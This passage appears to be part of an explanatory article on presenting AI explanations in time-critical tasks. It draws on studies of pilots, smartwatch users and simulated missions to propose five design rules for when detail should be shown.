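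Another option is for users to read the detail before an emergency. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for pilots, many pilots in one group used the system during normal flight to prepare for a possible diversion to Casablanca. When an emergency came, the system confirmed the plan they already had, so they needed less time to verify it. In another scenario with little time, pilots tended to check only the nearest airport, which they could do quickly even without AI. However, the differences in decision time between the versions of the AI were not statistically significant, so the benefit of preparing early needs a larger test.

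### Practical rules

These results support some modest rules for urgent tasks:

- **Begin with a good fixed display.** In Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment, people decided faster with more detail always on display than with less, and giving them the choice brought no further benefit.
- **Keep short explanations visible.** In Wang and colleagues' smartwatch experiment, hiding a few words and icons behind a button saved no time and annoyed most participants.
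- **Don't count on users to open details when the stakes are high.** Tatasciore and colleagues' students asked for more when a mission looked hard, but not when a mistake would cost them more. The system should show the evidence itself when following bad advice would do the most harm, as with light armor in Akash and colleagues' mission.
- **Don't remove details just because trust has settled.** In Wang's study, differences in trust between displays did not bring significant differences in points.
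- **Give people time with the details beforehand.** The pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* who had prepared a plan had less to check when the emergency came, although this rule rests on the weakest evidence of the five.
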